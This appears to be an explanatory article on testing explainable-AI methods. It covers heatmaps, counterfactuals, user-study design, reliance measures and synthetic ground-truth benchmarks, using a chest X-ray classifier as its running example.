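# Testing explanation methods in machine learning on synthetic and real tasks

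## Explanation methods and the three ways of testing them

Explanation methods in machine learning describe to people why a model produced an output, or how the model works in general. Researchers also call the field explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. It exists because many of the most accurate models, especially neural networks, store what they have learned as millions of numerical weights, and nobody can read a reason directly from them. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from such a model has to rely on a simpler account of it, as does an engineer who wants to know whether the model will still work at another hospital.

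That simpler account can be wrong, or correct but useless, so researchers test explanation methods. A testbed consists of the data, model, task, participants and measures they use in such a test.

### Explaining one X-ray classifier

A chest X-ray classifier is a good running example because researchers have tried nearly every kind of explanation on one. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a neural network on about 76,000 X-rays from the hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. The network scores each X-ray for 14 findings, such as a mass or an enlarged heart, and flags any finding whose score passes a threshold. Suppose it flags a mass, and a radiologist wants to know why.

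The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. For an image, these scores form a heatmap. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the hope that physicians could use heatmaps to see whether the model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant spots.

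Chapagai and colleagues computed heatmaps in three ways. Grad-CAM starts from the network's last layer of image features, a coarse grid of 10 by 10 cells with 1,024 channels. It weights each channel by how strongly the mass score depends on it, adds up the weighted channels in each cell, drops the negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray. LIME blanks out patches of the image in 1,000 combinations, records how the score changes, and fits a weighted sum with one weight per patch. SHAP takes the difference between this image's score and the typical score for a set of background images, and divides it among the pixels. When the researchers measured how concentrated each heatmap was on the chest, Grad-CAM and SHAP gave similar results for this network, but LIME correlated only weakly with either.

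A concept-based explanation uses properties that a person would name instead of pixels. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) compares models that score an X-ray for 11 concepts, such as "mass" or "opacities", and then predict a diagnosis from those scores. One test image showed a mass at the hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung. One model classified it as "suspicious malignancy" and gave "mass" and "irregular hilum/mediastinum" as the explanation.

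Explanations can also point to similar examples. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, learns a small set of typical visual patterns, called prototypes, and compares each one with every location in a new image. It keeps the best match for each prototype and adds up the matches to reach its answer. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes the resulting explanation as "this region looks like that prototype". According to *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a version called XProtoNet adds up similarity over a whole region instead of using only the best-matching spot, because diseased areas on a chest X-ray vary a lot in size.

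A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have changed the output, such as the same X-ray altered until the network no longer flags a mass. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) ties the quality of a counterfactual to how close it stays to the original. Closeness alone isn't enough, because tiny pixel changes invisible to humans often change a classifier's output. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, addressed this problem with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They change the code slightly at each step so that the classifier's score falls, rebuild the image each time, and play the images as a short looping video in which the suspicious feature fades.

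Explanations can also take the form of rules. XpertXAI, one of the models that Rafferty and colleagues compared, gets from concepts to diagnosis through a decision tree, a branching series of conditions that a person can follow by hand. Newer models that handle both images and text can write out their reasoning in sentences, the way a radiologist might talk through a case. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) presents one such model.

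### Explaining afterwards, or building a model people can read

Heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP are post-hoc explanations, computed by a separate procedure after the network is trained. A decision tree needs no separate procedure because the tree is the model. ProtoPNet is closer to a decision tree, since its prototype matches are part of the calculation that produces the answer.

A readable model still needs testing, though some researchers argue otherwise. XpertXAI's tree is readable, but an ordinary opaque network supplies the concept scores that go into it. The explanation that users see is just the two concepts with the highest scores, whether or not the tree relied on them for that diagnosis. For the hilar mass, they were "mass" and "opacities". *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate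 explanations, cites another objection, that a readable model stops being readable once it is too large for a person to hold in mind.

### Faithful, convincing, useful

An explanation is faithful if it is accurate about what determines the model's output (some authors call this correctness or fidelity). It is convincing if it seems right to the person looking at it. It is useful if it helps that person do something, such as catch a wrong diagnosis. Evidence for one of these properties is usually not evidence for the others, though people often treat it that way.

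An explanation can convince experts without being faithful to the model. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on classifiers for pneumonia and for pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. They first measured how well each method's maps matched the areas that experts had marked as diseased, and a method called XRAI did best on both conditions. Then they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until none of the learned weights were left. A heatmap that depends on the model should now look very different. To pass, a map only had to differ from the original as much as two different patients' maps typically differ from each other. XRAI's maps changed less than this on both conditions, even though they had best matched the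 experts' markings.

Matching the experts' marks is only a proxy for convincing a radiologist, and XRAI did not match them especially well. It scored 0.519 on pneumonia, where 1 is perfect. Using the average of all the marked areas as the map for every patient scored 0.465, which was higher than the other seven methods.

In the reverse case, an explanation makes the model look wrong because it is wrong. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the reader study by Cohen and colleagues, describes a classifier that sometimes flagged a mass where the patient had a port, a small implanted device for giving drugs. The counterfactual video showed the port shrinking. This doesn't support the diagnosis, but it shows a radiologist that the classifier mistook the port for a mass.

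Faithful explanations can still be useless for a given task. The network that Chapagai and colleagues trained happens to have a structure in which the map behind Grad-CAM, before the negative values go, obeys an exact equation:

Σ M(u,v) = H × W × (z − b)

Here M(u,v) is the map's value in one grid cell, H and W are the grid's height and width in cells, z is the score for the finding and b is a constant that the network adds. The cells of the map therefore add up to the score. This holds only for the network's last step, and each cell already mixes information from a wide area of the X-ray, but few heatmaps have even this property. The Grad-CAM maps also passed the weight-randomization test.

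The researchers then tested whether the maps could help find the network's mistakes, at the original hospital and at hospitals in California and Vietnam. About half or more of the flags were wrong at every site, and heat on the chest was almost no help in identifying them. At the Vietnamese hospitals, 57% of this network's flags were false. Keeping only the half in which the network was most confident cut that to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps cut it to 50%. This is probably because the features that the network wrongly treats as strong evidence for a mass are also in the chest. No radiologists took part, so the study can't rule out that a human reader would get more out of the maps than this measure did.

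Written reasoning raises the opposite worry, that an explanation may be useful without being faithful. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, expert radiologists who saw the full reasoning felt more confident and finished their reports faster. Saving time is useful, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that such reasoning often sounds plausible but has little to do with the model's internal computations. They also note that leading models can score well on image benchmarks without receiving any image.

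Confidence is also a poor measure of usefulness. Cohen and colleagues showed two radiologists 240 predictions, half of them false, and asked them to rate their confidence in each on a five-point scale. The counterfactual videos raised confidence in the true predictions by 0.15 points compared with heatmaps. Confidence in the false predictions didn't change significantly, though ideally it would have dropped, and the radiologists still found false predictions hard to spot.

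### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation in the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed sorting tests by who takes part and what they do, and reviews still use their scheme.

The top level is application-grounded evaluation, in which real people perform real tasks. For the X-ray classifier, radiologists would diagnose patients with and without the explanations, and the researchers would count errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim favour this approach when researchers have a concrete application in mind, because it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose. They allow a shortened version of the task, as long as the participants are still experts. As a demanding baseline, they suggest measuring how much explanations written by other humans help. However,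 radiologists are expensive and busy, and a badly designed experiment wastes their time.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks. Volunteers with no medical training might see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output, a task called forward simulation. Such studies are cheaper, can include many more people, and let the experimenter control things like time pressure. They suit general questions, such as which kind of explanation people grasp fastest. They only work if the simple task keeps the essence of the real one, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list how to ensure this as an open problem.

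Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a score that stands in for the quality of the explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree, with shallower trees scoring better. Such a proxy is most appropriate once someone has validated it, for instance by showing in an experiment that people understand such trees. Without validation, a researcher can keep improving a score that has no known link to understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim make exceptions for methods that are too immature to test on people and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

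Nauta and colleagues collect objections to treating human judgment as the final test of an explanation. The most serious is that participants favour simple explanations that fit their expectations, which penalizes methods that reflect the network more accurately. I think supporters and critics of this test can both be right, because they are talking about different properties.

Only tests with people can show whether they understand an explanation or work better with it. A computed test can detect some failures of faithfulness that people cannot see. For example, no volunteer could have told by looking at XRAI's maps that they barely depended on the network's weights. Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice that the claim of the research should match the type of evaluation applies to both kinds of test.

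### How often anyone tests with people

The best-known figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, then searched the titles and abstracts for signs of testing with people. They read the 253 papers that remained. Only 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included any kind of human evaluation.

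That figure is probably too low. The second search looked for words like "human" or "user" next to words like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The list left out "study", so the search would miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study", a very common phrase in this field. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found.

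Nauta and colleagues instead examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer science conferences. They found that 22% included a user study, which is the better estimate for new methods at leading conferences, at least for those years. Of those studies, 23% used domain experts, or about one in twenty of all the papers. A third of the papers offered only hand-picked examples. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the user studies they analysed had shortcomings, such as no comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations.

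### Why real data rarely contains the right explanation

Most papers, then, depend on computed tests or on examples that look good. Real data doesn't come with correct explanations, as Christoph Molnar points out in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning. Researchers therefore can't run the obvious computed test on it, which is to compare each explanation with the correct one. Only simulated data comes with something close to a correct explanation.

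The X-ray classifier shows why. Radiologists can outline a mass, but their outline doesn't record what the network used. The network may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without any meaningful connection to it, such as a hospital tag in the corner of the image. If a heatmap highlights the tag, either the network relies on the tag and the heatmap is faithful, or the network relies on the lung and the heatmap is wrong. Examining the image more closely won't show which is true, and neither will the weight-randomization test. That test can expose a heatmap that ignores the model, but, as Nauta and colleagues stress, it can't establish that a heatmap which passes is correct.

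One solution is to design a task where the correct explanation is known in advance. An experimenter can add a mark to some X-rays, arrange the labels so that only the mark predicts them, confirm that the trained network depends on the mark, and then check whether the heatmap highlights it. This provides a ground-truth explanation, as distinct from a ground-truth diagnosis, which is the main reason to build artificial testbeds.

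## Choosing the question, the task and the comparison

Researchers can plant a mark in an X-ray to test whether a heatmap is faithful to the network, but this doesn't show whether the heatmap helps anyone. To find that out, they need to give participants a task, and the right task depends on what the researchers want to claim.

| Claim | Task | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
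| People understand the model | Forward simulation: predict the model's output | Whether they can anticipate the model | Whether this helps them do anything else |
| People understand the model | Verification: judge whether a proposed output is really the model's | Whether they notice an output that doesn't fit | Whether they could have predicted the output themselves |
| People understand the model | Counterfactual question: predict the output after a change to the input | Whether they know what the output depends on | Changes the experimenter didn't try |
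| People can find its flaws | Flaw discovery: decide whether the model has a fault, and which | Detection, and false alarms if some models are sound | Whether they would have looked without being asked |
| People decide better | Decisions with AI advice | The quality of the final decisions | Why the decisions improved |

### Testing understanding

Forward simulation is easy to run badly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many explanations reveal the model's prediction. LIME's output, for example, includes the predicted probability, so participants can read off the prediction. If the model is usually right, participants can also score well by ignoring it and solving the problem themselves.

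Hase and Bansal therefore gave students 16 examples with the model's outputs and asked them to predict its outputs for new inputs. The students then saw the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. The test inputs were balanced between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong, and the students had to answer every item. Of five explanation methods, only LIME had a clear overall effect on either dataset. It raised the students' accuracy on income records by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. The students always saw the explanations second, so some of that gain could come from practice, although several other methods produced almost no change.

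Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a counterfactual question that asks people what they would have to change in the input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to score. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this second form for language models. The question can accompany any kind of explanation, including a heatmap.

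The result depends on which changes the experimenter picks and who predicts the model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked judges to predict how a language model would answer altered yes/no questions, with and without its written explanation of the original answer. Explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average, but a stronger judge's by only about 15. When the altered questions added relevant facts, the stronger judge was right 63% of the time without an explanation, which left less room for improvement.

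Verification is usually easier than prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of telling a model's true output from a corrupted one. However, participants may only check whether the explanation and the output agree, which they can do even when the explanation is unfaithful.

### Testing flaw discovery and decisions

A flaw-discovery task needs a known flaw, and preferably some models without it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) trained one text classifier on data that included toxic comments and another on data that didn't. A judge had to decide which data a model was trained on. Showing the judge the model's five most important internal features raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points. The judge was a language model standing in for a person, so the size of the gain may not carry over to people, but the same experiment could be run with them.

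Guo and colleagues treat all such tests as decision problems. The experimenter must specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, and a payoff for each combination. In their medical example, a biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and skipping it has a fixed payoff ε between 0 and 1. The expected payoff of a biopsy is the probability of disease, so the doctor should do one whenever that probability is above ε. If ε is 0.5, an explanation that correctly moves the doctor's estimate from 20% to 40% improves the doctor's beliefs but not the decision, because both estimates are below ε.

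They also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction can't help an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the truth. Explanations can still help real people, but only by helping them use information they were failing to use. It therefore makes sense to run a small pilot without explanations first, to see how much room people have to improve. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on judging the sentiment of reviews, they found that the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgments didn't already reflect. The experimenters could have learned from a pilot that explanations wouldn't help much.

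### What ratings measure

Many studies instead ask participants what they thought of the explanation. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about what makes a product review look fake. A language model then wrote explanations based on those cues, using a prompt that asked for them to be "convincing" and "trustworthy". In the main study, 166 people compared these explanations with highlighted words on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured the written explanations. Participants favoured the written explanations on every measure, with scores of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for "decision support".

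Naveed and colleagues measured "decision support" by asking participants whether they agreed with statements such as "The explanation helped me make a better decision." They didn't score any decisions. Satisfaction and understandability ratings correlated at about 0.99, and trust and decision support ratings at about 0.96, so participants seem to have formed one general impression and reported it several times. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, and also that they didn't measure behaviour or faithfulness.

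The study is good evidence that people prefer the written explanations, which matters to a shop that wants its customers to read them, but it isn't evidence that customers would spot more fake reviews. If an explanation is written to convince, customers might trust it just as much when the classifier is wrong.

Some ratings studies have no comparison. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, report that explanations improved people's confidence in a system, but all 20 participants got explanations.

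Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they don't trust because they have to. Ratings of trust and satisfaction are best treated as measures of attitude, not performance. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, these ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped.

### The comparison arms

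*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) includes most of the useful comparisons in one experiment. In each arm, 80 crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive.

| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer (prediction only) | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
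| The answer and a heatmap over the words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *AI alone, without a person* | *87.0%* |

The heatmap arm scored 21 points higher than the no-AI arm. This shows that the AI's answer and the heatmap help when given together, but the answer alone might account for the whole gain. The no-AI arm is still necessary because it shows how well people do by themselves.

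The prediction-only arm separates the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the model's answer. Showing both gained almost 11 points over showing the answer alone. Any claim about the effect of an explanation needs this comparison. Researchers can also make it within one person, by revealing the model's answer first and the explanation afterwards. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did this and found no improvement from adding the explanation. The drawback of this design is that people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

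Comparing an explanation with a simpler alternative tests whether it is worth building. In Lai and Tan's experiment, one sentence about the AI's accuracy did about as well as the heatmap. Researchers can also compare the explanation with the AI's confidence in each answer or, in tests of understanding, with a plain grid of inputs and the model's outputs. If the explanation doesn't beat these, it may still work, but there is little reason to build it.

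Comparing a real explanation with a deliberately uninformative one tests whether the content matters. Lai and Tan highlighted random words in one arm of their study. Participants accepted 73.4% of the AI's answers with the random heatmap and 78.7% with the real one, so the content had some effect. However, in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, the real heatmap raised accuracy by 10 points over showing the prediction alone and the random one raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Most of the benefit apparently came from having any highlighting, whether real or random.

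This makes sense because people were at chance on the task and the AI was right 87% of the time, so almost anything that made them accept more of its answers would raise their accuracy. Even falsely telling them that the AI was only 50% accurate raised their accuracy more than showing its answer alone.

Random highlighting can mislead people, so a real explanation might beat this control only because the control did harm. Random highlighting helped people here, but a true but uninformative statement is often a safer control. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used such statements while teaching 189 people when to start claiming a US Social Security pension. One uninformative explanation was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", whereas a useful one was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly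 payments.

In a later test without help, people who had seen useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.9 for those who had seen none. The useful group's error was significantly smaller than the empty group's but not significantly smaller than that of the group with no explanations, though the useful group earned significantly higher bonuses than both. The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, so we can learn more from the experiment about how to build a control than about any algorithm.

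In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same team argues that comparing an explanation with none is too weak a test, because people will prefer almost any explanation to none. In their pension study, however, empty explanations left people no more satisfied with their practice than no explanations did. An uninformative arm is still worth including, because Lai and Tan's random heatmaps changed what people did.

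Comparing computed explanations with ones written by people helps to interpret a failure. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) included expert-written explanations in its sentiment tasks, which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Accuracy was about the same with the expert explanations as with just the AI's answer and confidence. When even expert explanations don't help, the problem is probably the task or the way the explanations are displayed. If the expert explanations had helped and the computed ones hadn't, the explanation method would be the more likely cause.

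### Accuracy, reliance and beating the better of the two

Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. Overreliance is accepting the AI's wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting its correct ones. Researchers should report overreliance as a share of the AI's wrong answers and underreliance as a share of its correct answers.

We can't tell from an acceptance rate alone how accurate people's decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who accept two-thirds of its answers. They score 100% if they reject exactly the wrong answers, but 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

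Even the separate rates can mislead, because a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer independently. To deal with this, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed have participants give their own answer first, then see the AI's and revise if they wish. This design allows two further measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. The design is somewhat less realistic, since many real systems show their answer immediately.

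*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead defines overreliance as following the AI more than a rational decision-maker would, and underreliance as following it less. This seems fairer in one respect, because someone who follows an AI that is right 95% of the time, and has no sign that this case is different, hasn't reasoned badly when the AI turns out to be wrong. The simpler definition is easier to measure, and it still records what went wrong in each case.

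Finally, researchers can ask whether a person with an AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues call this complementary performance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls it human-AI synergy, and uses "augmentation" for doing better than the person alone. Lai and Tan's participants were much more accurate with the AI's help than unaided people were, but they reached 74.6% at best, compared with the AI's 87%, so using the AI alone would have been better if only accuracy mattered.

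Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons of people working with generative AI against people working alone, and found an average advantage of 0.53 standard deviations for those with AI. In the only 171 comparisons that also included the AI working alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Gains over unaided people were larger where the AI gave explanations, but this finding compares different studies, so it can't replace a test in which some participants see the AI's predictions without explanations.

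### How the AI's error rate can decide the verdict

In a task with two options, a person who rejects a wrong AI answer automatically gives the right one. Let q be the share of AI answers that are right, a the share of right answers that people accept, and w the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then:

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

Suppose that without explanations, people accept 90% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. The explanations have reduced underreliance (rejecting right answers) by 5 percentage points and increased overreliance (accepting wrong answers) by 15.

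If the AI is right 80% of the time, accuracy without explanations is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 80%. With explanations it is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 81%, so explanations help slightly. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the same behaviour gives 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 70% without explanations and 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 67% with them, so explanations lower accuracy.

The change in accuracy is 0.05q − 0.15(1 − q), or 0.20q − 0.15, which is zero when q is 75%. When explanations make people accept more of both right and wrong answers, the break-even value of q is the rise in the acceptance rate for wrong answers divided by the sum of the two rises, which here is 15/(5 + 15).

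The experimenter usually chooses q. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) set it at 80% in most of its maze-solving studies, because people in pilot studies scored 83.5% alone and an AI with similar accuracy gives them no reason to follow or ignore it blindly. Bansal and colleagues selected their test cases for a similar reason. These choices are sensible for studying complementary performance, but they can also determine whether explanations appear to help. With the acceptance rates above, explanations would raise accuracy by 1 point if q were 80% and lower it by 1 point if q were 70%.

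The AI's error rate in actual use may also differ. At the Vietnamese hospitals in the study by Chapagai and colleagues, 57% of the X-ray classifier's flags were false. If radiologists treated those flags the way the people in this example treat AI answers, explanations would lower their accuracy by more than 6 points.

If researchers report both acceptance rates, readers can apply the results to their own q. Doing so assumes that people behave the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, but people who notice that an AI is often wrong may accept fewer of its answers. Testing at two or more error rates would show how much this matters.

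Recent experiments suggest that the break-even point varies a lot. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI, mostly when it was wrong, and overall accuracy didn't change. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found more favourable results. Explanations raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice that people corrected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance. If these figures are taken at face value, explanations would help whenever the AI is right more than about 33% of the time. At the pessimistic end of the margin of error for wrong advice, the break-even point would be about 64%.

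## Building data for which the correct explanation is known

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by building the data, the model or both so that they know the correct explanation in advance, but they first have to decide what counts as correct.

### Two meanings of ground truth

The correct explanation can be defined as the features that determine the label in the data, or as the features that the trained model uses. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) sets out both definitions. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) use the second in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, so an explanation that reveals the model's use of a shortcut counts as correct.

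The two definitions often agree, because a good model tends to use the features that determine the label, but they can conflict. Suppose the label y is either 1 or −1. One sensor records the label plus random noise, x1 = y + n, and another records only the same noise, x2 = n. The best model computes x1 − x2, which is exactly y. If y is 1 and the noise is 3, the sensors read 4 and 3, and the model outputs 1. The model relies on x2 as much as on x1, although x2 is unrelated to the label.

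Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. But because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model predicts the disease better if it corrects for age.

Even if the noise in the two sensors is only correlated, not identical, the best linear model gives x2 a weight of −c × s1/s2 for every unit of weight on x1, where c is the correlation and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise in x1 and x2. With a correlation of 0.8 and s1 twice as large as s2, the unrelated feature gets a weight 1.6 times as large as that of the informative one, with the opposite sign.

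Whether an explanation should highlight x2 depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer deciding which sensor to unplug needs to know that the model uses x2, but highlighting it would mislead a scientist looking for causes of a disease. Haufe and colleagues argue that most purposes, including checking a model for faults, require the highlighted features to be related to the label. LIME, SHAP, gradients and counterfactuals can all give importance to suppressors such as x2. Tests that remove a feature and measure the change in the model's accuracy don't detect this, because removing x2 does make the model less accurate.

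This is a good objection to how people read heatmaps, but a heatmap that highlights x2 isn't wrong about the model. The word "uses" is ambiguous here, because the output changes if an experimenter edits x2 alone but stays the same if the noise itself changes, which changes both readings.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively requires that a feature be related to the label to count as important. This can exclude features that predict the label only in combination. For example, if the label is 1 when two coin flips differ and 0 otherwise, neither flip predicts the label by itself, but together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that measures which look at one feature at a time give both features zero importance in such cases.

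### Getting the truth from the labelling rule

The simplest construction is a table of random numbers with a rule for the labels. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated 5,000 rows with 20 features each and used only the first five or six features to sort the rows into three classes. In the linear version, each class's score is a weighted sum of the first five features plus a little noise, and each row gets the class with the highest score. The correct importance of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, ignoring the sign, as a share of the total for that row. For the nonlinear versions, Katakam adjusted each feature very slightly, measured how the true score changed, and multiplied that by the feature's value.

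The correct explanation comes from the rule used to build the data, which the network may not have learned exactly. The networks classified 92% of new rows correctly in the linear version and about 85% in the others. Katakam scored explanations only on rows that the network got right, which removes the most obvious mismatches. But the networks in the nonlinear versions fitted every training row even though the labels contained random noise, so they must have memorized some of the noise, perhaps by using the irrelevant features. If they did use those features, a faithful explanation would lose points for showing it.

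Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, built artificial medical records from the screening guidelines for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each document contained 17 real sentences from a public collection of hospital notes: one about an infection, six about signs of inflammation such as a fast heartbeat, and ten about other things. Software then marked which terms were negated, as in "no signs of infection". They labelled a document "septic" if the infection term and at least two of the inflammation terms were not negated. They also added 20,000 documents that contained none of these terms.

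The correct explanation for each document is its list of medical terms and the words that negate them. The negation software makes mistakes, but the labels are based on its output, so the rule still holds.

Sushil and colleagues trained several networks on these documents and compared the words most important to each network with the correct list. One network was nearly 5 percentage points more accurate than another but matched the list only about half as well. They suggest that the more accurate network relied on words outside the list. Even though they knew how the labels were made, the list didn't show exactly which words a network needed. It included every word of "no signs of", although "no" might be enough, and left out punctuation that shows where a negation ends.

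### Rendered scenes

Computer graphics make it possible to know exactly which pixels belong to which object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, rendered 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about the scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?"

Each question comes with a small program that filters the objects by size, colour and shape until one is left, then reads off its material. Running the program on the scene's list of objects identifies the target, and the renderer provides the pixels it covers. Those pixels are the correct explanation, so a good heatmap should have high values there and low values elsewhere. The correct heatmap depends on the question as well as the scene, which makes it harder for a method to score well by highlighting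 whatever stands out.

The CLEVR-XAI dataset has 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones, for which the correct explanation is less clear. For "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", the correct region of the image could be the cube, the objects to its left, or both. Arras and colleagues therefore made several versions of the correct region for complex questions. The narrowest contains only objects that the question's program has to single out, like the cube, and the widest contains every object that any filtering step returned.

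The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, but that doesn't prove it looked only at the target. As a check, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The scores of the three best explanation methods rose by at most 0.02, which suggests that the network focuses on the target for other questions too. But this check relies on the heatmaps that the benchmark is meant to test. A more direct check would be to recolour the sphere and see whether the answer changes.

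### Scoring an explanation against the truth

Suppose an image has ten cells and the target fills three of them, A, B and C. A heatmap gives these values, which add up to 1:

| Cell | A | B | C | D | E | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Heat | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Arras and colleagues use two scores. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total heat that falls inside the target, here 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.55. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the k hottest cells that are inside the target, where k is the number of cells in the target. Here k is 3 and the hottest cells are A, D and E. Only A is in the target, so the score is 1/3.

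An older score, intersection over union, requires a cut-off. If cells with at least 0.10 count as highlighted, those cells are A, B, D and E. Two of them are in the target, and five cells are either highlighted or in the target, so the score is 2/5. This score is lower when a heatmap doesn't cover the whole object, even if the network needed only part of it.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a similarity score that also compares the amounts. For each cell, it takes the smaller of the true value and the heatmap's value, then adds these up. If the true value is one third in each target cell, the score is 0.33 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.48.

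When each part of an image has a true importance, researchers can also check whether the explanation ranks the parts in the right order. Suppose the true order for a bird is beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, and the explanation swaps the beak and the wings. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders is 1 minus 6 times the sum of the squared differences in rank, divided by n(n² − 1), where n is the number of parts. Here it is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. The correlation depends only on the order, so it would still be 0.9 if the explanation gave the wings a hundred times the importance of everything else.

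These choices can change which method scores best, and so can a method's settings. Integrated gradients adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel as a baseline image gradually turns into the real one. Arras and colleagues found that it did well with a baseline of the images' average colour, but scored only 0.27 on both measures with the black baseline that its inventors used. They tuned all ten methods on the benchmark, so the scores are closer to a best case than to what a user would get.

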